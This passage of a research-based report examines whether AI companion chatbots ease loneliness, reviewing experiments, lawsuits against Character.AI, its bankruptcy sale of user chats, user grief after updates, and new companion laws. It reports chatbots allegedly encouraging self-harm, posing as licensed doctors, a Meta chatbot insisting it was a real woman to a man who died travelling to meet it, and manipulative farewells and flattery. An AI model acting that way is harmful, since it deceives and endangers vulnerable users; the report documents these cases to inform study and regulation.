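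Participants also rated how much the chatbot made them feel heard, for example by seeming to put itself in their shoes. Jessie averaged 71 out of 100, the assistant 25 and the limited bot 12. These ratings accounted for most of Jessie's advantage, and ratings of how competently it kept up a conversation for a smaller part. This explanation is plausible, but people who simply enjoyed the chat may have rated Jessie highly on everything. The assistant was also unusually cold because the researchers had instructed it to be, so the gap between a companion app and ordinary ChatGPT is probably narrower.

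### Relief that starts again each day

The same team followed people for a week in April 2024. One group talked to Jessie for 15 minutes a day and rated their loneliness before and after each chat. A control group rated their loneliness once a day and did not talk to Jessie. The main analysis covered the 314 people in the Jessie group and the 362 in the control group who completed all seven days.

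Over the week, loneliness averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it. The drop was largest on the first day and then stayed about the same. After their chats, Jessie's users were roughly 5 points less lonely than the control group, and this gap did not grow during the week. Both groups became less lonely over the seven days, so that general decline cannot be attributed to Jessie.

Adding the 5-point gap to 30.7 puts the control group's average at about 36, so people with a companion were about as lonely before each chat as people without one. Any relief from the day before seems to have worn off. De Freitas now describes the benefit as "acute rather than durable relief". Feeling better for fifteen minutes a day is worthwhile, but it is a different benefit from becoming less lonely in the long run.

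### Two weeks with Sam, a fellow student or a journal

The second experiment involved 296 first-term students at the University of British Columbia. The team chose new students because moving away from home and old friends puts them at risk of loneliness. For two weeks, each student had one daily task on Discord, a messaging app. Some texted a randomly chosen first-year student. Some texted Sam, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o mini with instructions to listen, validate feelings and show empathy. The rest wrote one sentence about their day. Everyone completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the trial and on day 15. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, according to *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025), the thesis that first reported the trial.

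According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a person, and by about 2% among those who texted a chatbot named Sam or kept a journal. Effort does not explain the difference between texting a person and texting Sam, because students in both groups sent between eight and ten messages a day.

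Students felt less negative after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, UBC News reports. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) describes a similar lift in mood after texting a person. Over the two weeks, though, only the students with a human partner became less lonely. Afterwards, 33% of those students kept in touch with their partner, while 14% of Sam's users kept chatting with Sam.

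With about 99 students in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of at least √(16 ÷ 99), or 0.4 standard deviations. Sam could have been better than the journal by 0.2, and the researchers would probably have missed it. The trial may overstate the human partner's benefit. In a simple comparison between groups of this size, a difference has to be about 0.28 to count as significant, so when a small trial finds an effect, chance has often made the estimate too large. The students in the human group also came in pairs. When two of them got on well, both scores probably improved together, so 99 students in pairs provide less information than 99 students taking part on their own.

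### What the human partner had that Sam lacked

Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of expressed empathy cannot explain why it did worse. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the trial, points instead to the students' own empathy, which they showed far less of towards Sam than towards a fellow student. She suspects that supporting someone else makes people feel that they matter, much as Lott and Hasselberger argued about friendship. But Li's team did not assign anyone to give more or less support, and students who were already becoming less lonely may have been able to give more of it.

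The researchers also suggest that a message means more when the sender gave something up to write it. A student who writes back during exams has chosen to do that instead of revising, whereas Sam had nothing else to do. Fisher, in *The human advantage we're not leveraging*, sums this up as "infinite patience may not be infinitely satisfying". If so, a companion's constant availability, which defenders count among its main strengths, may make its attention less valuable.

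Their third, more practical suggestion is that a fellow student can bring you along to a study session or a volleyball game, where you meet other people. If this happened, some of the fall in loneliness came from people outside the chat, and a partner in another city would have helped less. Researchers could check this by pairing some students with someone at their university and others with someone across the country.

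De Freitas raises two objections. Students with a human partner had briefly met that partner in the laboratory before the texting began, and it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Even a short meeting could matter because the partner is no longer a stranger, and a chatbot that forgets what users tell it is a poor example of a companion. The meeting cannot explain why Sam did no better than a one-sentence journal, but a lack of memory could. Repeating the trial with a chatbot that clearly remembers would settle whether it does.

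Fisher also points out that the researchers instructed Sam not to press students to talk about themselves. Commercial companions often try hard to build a bond, so people might become more attached to them than to Sam. She also thinks that much of the benefit came from the researchers, who found each student a partner and required both to turn up. Few lonely people have anyone to do this for them. The trial is good evidence for a university choosing between a chatbot and a scheme for pairing students, but weaker evidence for a student who has no such scheme and is deciding whether to use an app.

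### How both results can hold

De Freitas and his co-authors asked people how lonely they felt minutes after a chat, while the British Columbia team asked once, at the end of two weeks. The two experiments' results agree where their measurements overlap. Students felt better just after talking to Sam, and the daily relief that Jessie gave did not build up from day to day.

The human partners were different too. The one compared with Jessie was an anonymous online worker whom the participant would never meet again. The one compared with Sam was at the participant's university, wrote every day and might become a friend. Two weeks with the second partner would probably do more good than fifteen minutes with the first.

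However, even a single conversation with a person can help more than one with a chatbot. In a randomised study of 297 people, *Physiologically Stressful, Socially Connecting* (Proctor, Birmingham and colleagues, 2026) found that talking to a person reduced loneliness more than talking to a chatbot did. The result probably depends on the person. *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?* (Folk, Yu and Dunn) found that people felt more connected after a supportive conversation with ChatGPT than after one with a less supportive human. The same companion could therefore look good beside a bored stranger and bad beside a warm one, so a company or a critic could bias the comparison by choosing the person.

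People can enjoy talking to an AI and still end up lonelier. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked some French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The study had 12,365 participants, about half in each group (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*). Those who talked to an AI rated the conversations as enjoyable, but by the end they were lonelier and less satisfied with life than the control group, ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

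This is the best evidence so far that AI conversations can displace human company, because participants were randomly assigned to have them. With groups of about 6,000, the experiment could detect differences as small as 0.05 standard deviations, so the harm to the average person may have been slight. The experiment had no group that talked with a human partner, and it asked ordinary adults to discuss personal matters with an AI whether or not they wanted company. Fréget suggests that some conversations may have prolonged people's brooding and left them less inclined to call somebody or go out. A companion that challenged people's grievances as well as listening to them might have a different effect.

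### Friends, isolated people and honest companions

The experiments with Jessie and Sam used strangers as the human partners, so neither shows how a companion compares with a close friend. Researchers can't assign people a close friend, but they could recruit people who already have one and randomly assign them to spend fifteen minutes each evening either on the phone with that friend or with a companion. This would also show whether the friendship suffers when the calls stop.

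Munn and Weijers make their strongest case for isolated people with no willing partner, but these experiments did not focus on that group. Petrova notes that most of the British Columbia students were not very lonely at the start. Elizabeth Dunn, the trial's senior author, thinks a companion could be valuable to more isolated people, such as some older adults, and says in APS's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that research on severely lonely people is urgently needed. In a Guangzhou survey, the gap in loneliness between users and non-users was widest among people with few contacts. Stanford HAI reports lower well-being among people with limited social networks who seek emotional support from companions. Either pattern could reflect who chooses to use a companion, so these surveys don't settle whether companions help isolated people.

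Two weeks is also a short time in a friendship. Sam may still have been a novelty, and the students had barely got to know each other. Over six months, the human pairs might have become close, or most of them might have stopped writing, while a companion would still be replying.

The largest gap is in honesty. Sam's instructions said that it was not a human peer, but they also told it to be positive and supportive, and a friend who is always positive will sometimes have to flatter. Jessie was meant to be caring and friendly. Neither team tested a companion that would disagree with a user, for example by telling him that his sister had a point.

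Honesty might make a companion less appealing. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 German students exchange written answers to questions with a partner. The students didn't know that their partners' answers had been prepared in advance, some by other students and some by a language model playing invented characters. When students believed that every partner was human, the model's answers to personal questions made them feel closer to their partner (an average of 4.5 on a nine-point scale) than real people's answers did (3.9). The likely reason is that the invented characters revealed more about themselves, which an honest companion couldn't do because it has no life to reveal.

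An honest companion would also have to say that it is an AI. Students who believed they were talking to an AI felt less close to their partner (3.7 compared with 4.2), though closeness still grew by about a point during the exchange. However, Folk and colleagues found signs that a chatbot loses some of its advantage when it claims to be too human. Disclosure may therefore reduce closeness less for people who already know they are talking to a machine, as nearly all users of companions do.

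### A fair test of an honest companion

A trial of the philosophers' claim would need four groups of people, with either an honest companion, a flattering companion, a human partner or no partner. The two companions should run on the same model, with the same memory, warmth and typical length of reply. Both should say that they are software, claim no feelings or past, and let users leave without pressing them to stay. The only difference would be that the honest companion would disagree with users when it had reason to, while the flattering one would take their side. Evaluators would audit both in advance, for example by describing the same quarrel from each person's point of view, and the researchers would keep the model unchanged until the trial ended.

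The human partners should be participants too, so that each can support the other. Each pair would text, as the AI companions do, and would not meet beforehand. Participants without a partner would write one sentence a day, which takes almost no time, to keep the same daily routine, and would answer the same questionnaires. The analysis should include everyone whose human partner stops replying, because reliability is part of what a companion is supposed to offer.

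The trial should recruit adults who have few friends or relatives to turn to and say they want more company. It should run for six months, with another survey three months after it ends. Participants would talk with their companion or partner for at least ten minutes a day, and the researchers would record any extra time, since any harm may come from heavy use.

The main outcome would be loneliness on an ordinary day at six months. The second would be hours spent with people other than the assigned partner. Researchers could also ask participants whether anyone depends on them, whether they have become more willing to raise a difficult subject with someone, and whether they would choose to start again. Dunn and two colleagues found that people who rehearsed a hard conversation with an AI were more likely to have it. A good companion might help its users most by preparing them for such conversations.

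To show that a companion is as good as a person, a researcher has to decide in advance how large a disadvantage would matter and then rule it out. Kleinert and colleagues did something similar when they tested whether closeness grew equally with humans and AI, using a limit of 0.35 standard deviations. For a trial about people's daily lives, 0.2 seems a sensible limit. The sample-size rule gives 400 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a disadvantage of that size if the companion and the person are equally good. It gives the same number for detecting an advantage of 0.2.

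The group with human partners should be larger, because partners' scores tend to correlate. If the correlation is 0.2, the group needs 1.2 times as many people, or 480. The trial would then need a total of 1,680 people at the end. If 70% stay for the full six months, the researchers would have to recruit 2,400.

| The honest companion's users, compared with people who had | Would support the claim | Would count against it |
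|---|---|---|
| A human partner | They are clearly less lonely (better), or the data rule out their being lonelier by 0.2 or more (as good) | They are clearly lonelier |
| No partner | They are clearly less lonely and see other people as much | They are no less lonely, or they see other people less |
| A flattering companion | They are clearly less lonely, or see more of other people | They are clearly lonelier and see no more of other people |

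With 400 people in each group, the plausible range extends about 0.14 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. If the honest companion's users ended up 0.05 standard deviations lonelier than people with a human partner, the true disadvantage could be at most about 0.19, and the companion would count as equally good. If they ended up 0.10 lonelier, the disadvantage could be as much as 0.24, and the result would be inconclusive.

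The French results are a reason to check on participants during the trial and to stop early if either companion is making them lonelier. They also make it more important to read each row of the table separately. The honest companion might do worse than the human partner but better than the journal. Charities and health services would then have good reason to look for willing partners first and to offer the companion to people they can't find a partner for. If the honest and flattering companions did equally well, the benefit would come from something they share, such as attention, and honesty would need a different defence, such as people's right not to be misled.

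## Looking for rare grave harm and for the harm of losing a companion

A trial like the one just outlined, with 1,680 people over six months, would probably include no suicides. Suicide is so rare that a companion could make it considerably more common without the effect showing up in most trials. Trials also provide little evidence about what happens when an attached user loses a companion, because researchers usually keep the system the same until the study ends. Evaluators need more than average scores to find either kind of harm.

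### Why averages miss rare harm

Suppose 2,000 people use a companion for a month, and none of them dies by suicide or goes to hospital after self-harm. By the three-over-*n* rule for clean audits, the true rate of such events could still be as high as 3 ÷ 2,000, or 0.15%. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a court filing in which US states said Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users, and 0.15% of 20 million is 30,000 people. The true figure could be far below that upper limit, but a trial that can't rule out 30,000 grave events is poor evidence that a product is safe.

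Even if someone comes to serious harm during a trial, the average may hardly change. If two out of 1,000 companion users each become lonelier by three standard deviations, the group's average loneliness rises by 0.006 standard deviations. A trial with 1,000 people per group can reliably detect only differences of about 0.13 or more. People in crisis may also stop answering questionnaires, in which case the data would not include them.

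Larger trials are not a practical solution. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the sample-size rule becomes

*people per group ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ (difference between the two rates)²*

where *p* is the average of the two groups' rates. Suppose, as a round figure, that 10 in every 100,000 participants would die by suicide within a year without a companion. To detect a doubling of that rate, researchers would need to follow about 240,000 people per group for a year. To detect a 10% rise, they would need nearly 17 million.

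### Where evidence of grave harm comes from

Most of what the public knows about grave harm comes from incident reports by families, journalists and doctors. A report usually starts with someone reading a person's chats after a tragedy, so we hear less about people whose relatives never unlocked the phone. Well-known products also attract more attention than obscure ones. And the reports don't include the number of users, so ten incidents could reflect a high risk in a small app or a low risk in a large one.

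Court records are more detailed, because lawyers can demand internal documents and full chat logs. But a complaint is one side's account, and that side's lawyers choose which messages to quote. Many cases settle before a judge or jury weighs the evidence, and courts may let companies black out parts of documents. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, but some of its allegations became public only in October, in an unredacted filing.

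A company's logs cover all its users, including those who never complain. But the company decides who sees the logs, and each user's record ends when they leave the app, so a user who died looks the same in the logs as one who got bored.

Automated searches of logs also produce many false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million users are in crisis, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 900 people in crisis and 9,990 who are not, so about one flag in twelve is right. A company that reported all 10,890 as at risk would overstate the number in crisis roughly elevenfold. Counting only the cases its staff had confirmed might miss most of the real ones.

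Evaluators can also test companions with crisis scripts, in which a simulated user mentions suicidal thoughts, either openly or in passing. They check whether the companion notices, drops any role it is playing and encourages the user to contact someone who can help. According to De Freitas, similar audits have found that companion apps often respond inappropriately to depression, anxiety and thoughts of self-harm. Scripts let evaluators find a fault before anyone is hurt, but simulated users tend to express themselves more clearly than real ones, and companies can train a model to pass a familiar script. A bad reply also doesn't always cause harm, since many users would ignore it.

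### The lawsuits against Character.AI

In November 2023, Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide after confiding suicidal thoughts to a chatbot on Character.AI. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of emotional involvement with another Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued the company that October, claiming that the app lacked proper safeguards and that its design was addictive.

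Two families in Texas sued the company in December 2024. One family alleged that a chatbot brought up self-harm unprompted and said it felt good, and that their 17-year-old son then began to harm himself. That month, the company introduced a separate model for users under 18, clearer notices that characters are not real people, and a reminder after an hour of continuous use.

In October 2025, the company announced that from 25 November it would stop minors from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. According to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, it called these "extraordinary steps" and more conservative than its competitors' measures. A company may impose such a restriction out of caution or to limit its legal risk, so the restriction is not an admission that the chatbots had harmed anyone.

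Setzer's mother and the plaintiffs in related cases reached settlements with Character.AI and Google in January 2026, on undisclosed financial terms. Google had hired Character.AI's chief executive and licensed its technology. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI the same month, alleging that its chatbots endangered children. The later unredacted filing added claims that they had encouraged self-harm and extreme dieting. In May, Pennsylvania sued over characters that presented themselves as licensed doctors.

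| Claim | Who makes it | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| The app contributed to teenagers' deaths or self-harm | Families | The main cases ended in settlements, not verdicts |
| Chatbots encouraged self-harm and extreme dieting | Kentucky | An allegation |
| Chatbots claimed to be licensed doctors | Pennsylvania | An allegation, with a quoted conversation as evidence |
| Possible legal liabilities helped to make the business unviable | The company | Its own statement to the bankruptcy court |
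| The buyer will receive no data from under-18 accounts | The company | A promise about a sale that the court has yet to approve |

In its statement about its liabilities, the company made an admission about its finances but did not admit fault. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* likewise presents what happened to the children as the families' claims.

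### The sale of the app and its chats

Character Technologies, the company behind the app, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of its technology and for certain legal claims, but not for the app itself. Users therefore faced either a new owner or a shutdown. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company scheduled an auction for 1 December and said it was seeking to sell its assets free of existing claims. After such a sale, people with claims against the old company generally have to seek payment from the proceeds, not from the buyer.

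Two days after the bankruptcy filing, a coalition of states told the court that any sale would have to address child safety, age checks and privacy. In all, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for whoever acquired the platform and its users' data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the standard contract the company filed in November for buyers of the app contained none of these conditions. Any protection for the data would therefore have to come from elsewhere, such as the court's order approving the sale.

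On 24 November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject the auction plan, which they said covered chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). Each chat was linked to a user's profile, and the data included risk scores for users the company had flagged. The attorneys general also accused the company of breaking a promise never to sell users' data, according to the headline of Constantin's *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (2026). The day before the auction, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reported that a company had bid $10 million one day after it was formed, and that the deal put no privacy limits on the buyer.

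A different bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, won the app, its brand and its models for more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Character.ai denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer, saying that the new owner would keep the app running and needed the chats so that users could continue without interruption. It also promised not to transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

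That promise would meet part of the states' objection, but adults' most private conversations would still pass to an owner they did not choose. The promise also depends on the company knowing which users are minors. A 15-year-old who signed up as an adult could have her chats transferred with the adults'. The company has not explained in its announcement what will happen to the minors' chats that the buyer doesn't receive.

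### What the case can establish about cause

At a suicide rate of 10 per 100,000 people a year, about 2,000 of an app's 20 million users would die by suicide each year even if the app had no effect. Some of them would have talked to a companion on their last day. A few known deaths among users therefore don't show that an app raises the risk of suicide. They also don't show that the risk is low, because an app that raised the rate by 10% would cause 200 extra deaths a year, most of which might never be connected with it.

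Reverse causation is also hard to rule out in a single case, because a boy may turn to a chatbot when he is already depressed. To say that he would have survived without the app, we would have to know what he would have done instead on the evenings he spent using it, and whether he would have told anyone how he felt.

Chat logs can still show whether a chatbot raised the subject of self-harm, how it replied when a child mentioned suicide, and whether it discouraged the child from telling their parents. If a chatbot brought up self-harm first, as the Texas family alleged, that would be a serious failure even if the boy had already been harming himself. A court can also hold a company responsible for contributing to one death without knowing the app's average effect.

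The case against Character.AI is therefore a good reason to test how companions treat distressed children and to fix any problems found, but it doesn't show how often companions cause grave harm. Generalizing from it to other products is also risky, since Character.AI let users create their own characters and had a young audience.

### Users who credit a companion with preventing suicide

In one survey of Replika users that De Freitas cites, 3% reported that the app had helped to prevent their suicide. If we take seriously what bereaved families believe caused a death, we should also take seriously what these users believe about their own survival, because they know what they were thinking at the time.

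However, the 3% can't be a count of lives saved. It equals 3,000 in 100,000, or 300 times the annual suicide rate assumed above. Replika's users may be at much higher risk than average, and some had probably used it for more than a year, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The conversations probably eased suicidal thoughts in most of these people, which is valuable, but many of them would have survived without the app.

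The survey also has an unavoidable bias, because it could include someone who felt that Replika had saved him but not someone who had died after a harmful conversation. And the answers don't show what would have happened without Replika. One person might have had nobody else to talk to, while another might have rung a friend or a helpline.

The same companion could prevent some deaths and contribute to others, and if the numbers were equal, an average would hide both. A company could still reduce the harm without giving up the benefit, so good conversations with users at three in the morning don't excuse a bad reply to a child who mentions suicide.

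The people who rely on a companion most heavily in a crisis also have the most to lose if it changes or closes.

### Grief after an update

In February 2023, Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika without warning, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had announced in advance and which was reportedly colder and less flattering. A 2026 study by De Freitas and three co-authors in *Nature Human Behaviour* compared users' reactions to the two changes. According to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), they analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, written in the 30 days before and after each update.

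The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also became more common, and users of both systems wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. About 20% of the Replika posts and 15% of the ChatGPT posts that expressed the loss of an attachment also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

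*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the Replika analysis, reports that negative posts did not become more common in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023. Neither the season nor updates in general can therefore explain the reaction. But its counts imply a smaller rise in the share of negative posts than the later version, from about 25% to 38%, so the exact size of the change is uncertain.

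Posts are also an unreliable guide to how many users were upset. The daily number of posts quadrupled after the update, presumably because angry and grieving people had more reason to write than contented ones. Posts mentioning mental-health problems rose from 4 to 63, but as a share of all posts they rose only from 0.13% to 0.65%. The researchers read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious problems such as depression. Of these, 34 explicitly mentioned a mental-health struggle, and 32 attributed one to the changes in Replika. De Freitas told Boles that the team had measured people's language, not diagnosed anyone, and that Reddit users are probably more heavily involved than average.

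### How much users expect to mourn

To find out whether users would feel real loss or only annoyance, the researchers asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things they used or loved had ceased to exist. Expected mourning for Replika averaged 64 out of 100, which was lower than for a pet (75) but higher than for a favourite app, car, brand, voice assistant or game character. Users expected to be just as disappointed to lose a favourite app as to lose Replika, so the higher score for mourning probably reflects something about the relationship.

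The 101 Replika users who felt closer to their companion than to anyone except close family were recruited from Replika forums. They felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, and the researchers suggested that they were therefore more reclusive than most people. The mourning survey has a similar limit because Replika's chief executive helped post it on the company's official channels.

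In two further experiments, with 320 and 302 people, the team asked users of various companion apps to imagine an update.

| Imagined update | Expected mourning out of 100 |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| The companion stays the same | 8 |
| The companion stays the same, and users can go back to the old version | 16 |
| The companion becomes cold and rejecting | 51 |
| The companion becomes cold, but users can go back to the old version | 39 |
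| **Second experiment** | |
| The companion stays the same | 14 |
| The companion gets better at understanding language | 21 |
| The companion can talk to thousands more people and love hundreds of them at once | 40 |

The option to go back reduced expected mourning by about a quarter when the companion had turned cold, but slightly increased it when nothing had changed, perhaps because it made people wonder whether something had. The second experiment suggests that users may grieve over an update engineers consider an improvement. Participants agreed that a companion with hundreds of loves was technically more capable, but they still expected to miss the old one.

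These were imagined updates, and people often misjudge how they will feel. The real Replika update provided some evidence that a companion can be restored. Seven weeks after removing erotic role-play, Luka let users who had joined before February 2023 return to the earlier version.

The reaction to GPT-5 is harder to judge because some of what users missed may have been flattery. A less flattering model could be better for them and still feel like a friend who had turned cold. Similarly, Character.AI's restriction on minors may have protected some teenagers while cutting others off from a character they talked to every day. Companies should expect and prepare for users' grief after a safety measure, even though that grief doesn't prove the measure was wrong.

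Some of the anger over GPT-4o was more about fairness than grief. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* describes a study of 1,482 posts from a campaign to bring the model back. About 27% of the posts showed emotional attachment. When users strongly emphasised that the change had been forced on them, about half of the posts demanded rights, compared with 15% when they said little or nothing about force. Grief was about equally common in both groups, at 13% to 17%. The sample was small, but the study suggests that a company can't judge how many users are grieving from how many are protesting.

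### When a service closes

Users of Soulmate, a companion app, learned that it was in trouble a few days before they lost access. They had time to say goodbye, and a researcher, Jaime Banks, had time to recruit them for a study. She told Scientific American that they expressed "deep grief". Most of the 58 participants described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death. Most also tried to save their companion's personality to recreate it on another service.

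Updates cause similar distress in communities whose members support each other. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 of the most popular posts on a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, and coping with updates and loss was one of the six main themes. The posts described benefits more often than harm, but they are weak evidence about how most users fare, because they were selected for popularity in a community that exists to support such relationships.

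Human friendships often fade gradually, and friends who drift apart can sometimes reconnect. An AI companion never moves away or loses interest, so nothing in the relationship brings it to an end, but the company that runs it can end it for every user at once. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) includes both the lack of a natural ending and the risk that the product will be withdrawn among the traits that could make companions harmful, though its account of how they cause harm is speculative.

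A grieving user can use his chat history to rebuild a companion elsewhere, but the same history could embarrass him if a stranger bought it. In the Character.AI sale, the company says that transferring chats would preserve users' characters, while the states see a threat to privacy. Deleting all the chats would protect privacy but end the relationships. Neither choice suits every user, because some may want to keep their companions while others want their chats deleted.

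### A test before launch

Before launching a companion, a company should work out what would happen to an attached user if the system changed, failed or passed to another owner. It could start by imagining a widower who has talked to the companion every evening for two years and tells it things he tells nobody else.

If the company wants to make the companion less flattering, it could give the new version to 10,000 randomly chosen users out of a million and compare their distress over the next month with that of 10,000 who keep the old one. Groups of that size are easily large enough to detect a small average rise in distress. But even if nobody with the new version has a crisis, the true crisis rate could be 0.03%, or 300 people among the million. The company therefore needs people ready to help when everyone else gets the update, however well the test went. It should also ask the users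 in the test whether the companion still seems like the same one, since a technical score won't measure that.

The widower may also open the app one night and get an error message. The company should know how long an outage could last, whether he would see an explanation, and where he could turn if he were in danger. To know the last of these, it has to check whether the crisis information still loads when the model is down.

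A sale could affect his chats as well as his companion. An evaluator can ask whether the company's privacy promise binds a buyer, whether he could delete or download his messages first, and who would pay to keep the service running during a notice period if the company had run out of money. Character.AI's users learned the likely answers only after the bankruptcy, when they had already sent their messages.

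*“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) argues that users need a clear ending when a companion is shut down completely, and it found no platform that had deliberately designed one. Its suggestions, as summarized in *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?* on OpenAI's developer forum, include advance notice, a gradual "sunset mode" and readable copies of users' chats. These suggestions are sensible, but a farewell scene could easily make things worse if the companion begged the widower not to let it die. The company should test the ending with volunteers and ask them how they are a month later.

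An outsider who can't see these plans can still check how much warning the company gave users before its last major change, whether they could go back, and how long the company took to respond to those who were distressed. If a user has told the company that its companion is what stops him from killing himself, the company should help him find another source of support long before it has any plans to close.

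## Turning the results into design rules and law

A company or legislature that wants to make AI companions safer can tell users more, restrict how companions behave, limit who may use them, or act on what happens to users afterwards. The laws that states and countries have passed since 2025 mostly regulate notices, behaviour and age, and include little that would show whether users end up better or worse off.

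### Notices that the companion is a machine

By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI, and to have a procedure for referring people who mention suicide or self-harm to a crisis service. Ten add protections for minors, and several forbid chatbots from posing as mental-health professionals.

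California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is typical. It requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must always make this disclosure, and must repeat it and suggest a break at least every three hours.

A notice that a chatbot is not human can help people who mistake it for a person. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the American consumer group Public Citizen, describes a 76-year-old man who had recently had a stroke and believed that a Meta chatbot was a real woman. The chatbot insisted that it was real and gave him an address, and he died after a fall on his way there. A label on the screen might not have changed his mind while the chatbot was telling him the opposite. Washington State's law addresses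 this problem more directly, because it requires companies to prevent chatbots from expressly telling any user that they are human.

China's rules, which five government bodies introduced in July 2026, rely on a notice to treat dependence. When a user shows signs of it, the company must display an alert that the content comes from AI, according to *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (杨, 2026). Most regular users already know that they are talking to software, so they will learn nothing from the alert. The British adults in Kirk and colleagues' trial knew it, and many still felt sadder at parting as the month went on.

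The Chinese rules also require a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Claypool puts average daily use of Character.AI as high as 93 minutes, so even its typical user would rarely see a two-hour reminder, let alone a three-hour one.

Notices might have more effect if they included information users didn't already have, such as whether a trial had found the companion's users less lonely. One bill in the New York State Senate would require a warning that companions "can foster dependency". A company could test such a warning by showing it to a random half of new users and comparing how much the two halves used the companion over the following months.

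### Rules for the companion's replies

The evidence for banning some kinds of reply is better, because researchers have tested them in randomized experiments. Manipulative farewells, for example, keep people in conversations they have tried to end. China's rules require a service to stop as soon as a user asks to leave. An evaluator can check compliance with a few hundred scripted goodbyes, and users would probably lose little from such a rule.

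New York has gone much further for minors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed bill S9051B on 28 October 2026, as Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026) bars companies from offering twelve "unsafe" features to under-18s from 1 January 2027. They include suggesting that the companion is alive or feels human emotions, implying a personal relationship, flattering the user, offering personal opinions, and asking unprompted questions about the user's feelings. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

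SB 1119, or Adam's Law, became California's second law on AI companions on 10 September 2026 and has a similar list. According to the text published by CalMatters (2026), companies that allow child users must take "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion, expressing romantic interest in a child, encouraging reliance on it for emotional support, or suggesting that the child needs to return often.

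New York's definition makes no such allowance for reasonable effort. It covers a feature that produces a forbidden reply "at any point" in an interaction, which is a demanding standard for a language model. Suppose a chatbot sends children a million replies a day and flatters them in one out of every 10,000. That would be 100 forbidden replies a day, and if each counted as a violation, the penalties could reach $2.5 million a day. By the three-over-*n* rule, the company would need 30,000 test replies without any flattery to show that the rate was probably no higher than that. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the think tank Future of Privacy Forum finds it unclear whether one unexpected reply is enough to make a company liable.

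The law can also be unclear about which replies it forbids. The forum asks whether "I'm proud of you for telling me that" would be encouragement or illegal flattery. California bans only praise that is excessive for the context, which is closer to the usual meaning of flattery, but someone still has to judge the context. New York's ban on personal opinions could also discourage honesty. A companion that told a boy his sister had a point might be giving an opinion, although it could probably avoid doing so by describing how the quarrel might look to her.

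The evidence on warmth is mixed. Kirk and colleagues found no gain in well-being from a month of using relationship-seeking AI, so a ban on simulated feelings would probably do the average user little harm. But De Freitas and colleagues found that a caring chatbot gave more short-term relief than a cold one. A company afraid of penalties might remove sympathetic replies along with the false claims of feeling. If a 15-year-old asking for help with an equation then mentioned that nobody had spoken to her all week, the chatbot might respond only to the equation.

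Limits on memory raise a similar problem. New York bars companions from using health or personal information that a minor shared more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. The forum gives the example of a child who mentions a peanut allergy and the next day asks about a chocolate bar containing peanuts. The law might prevent the chatbot from using the earlier conversation to warn her. Adam's Law also turns memory off by default, but it exempts information needed for a child's safety, which seems clearly better.

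### Harm that builds up over many conversations

An AI companion can become hard to leave without ever sending a message that the rules forbid. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, imagines one that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells her it missed her, and invites her back whenever she feels misunderstood. No single message looks alarming, but over several months she may come to rely on the companion instead of on people.

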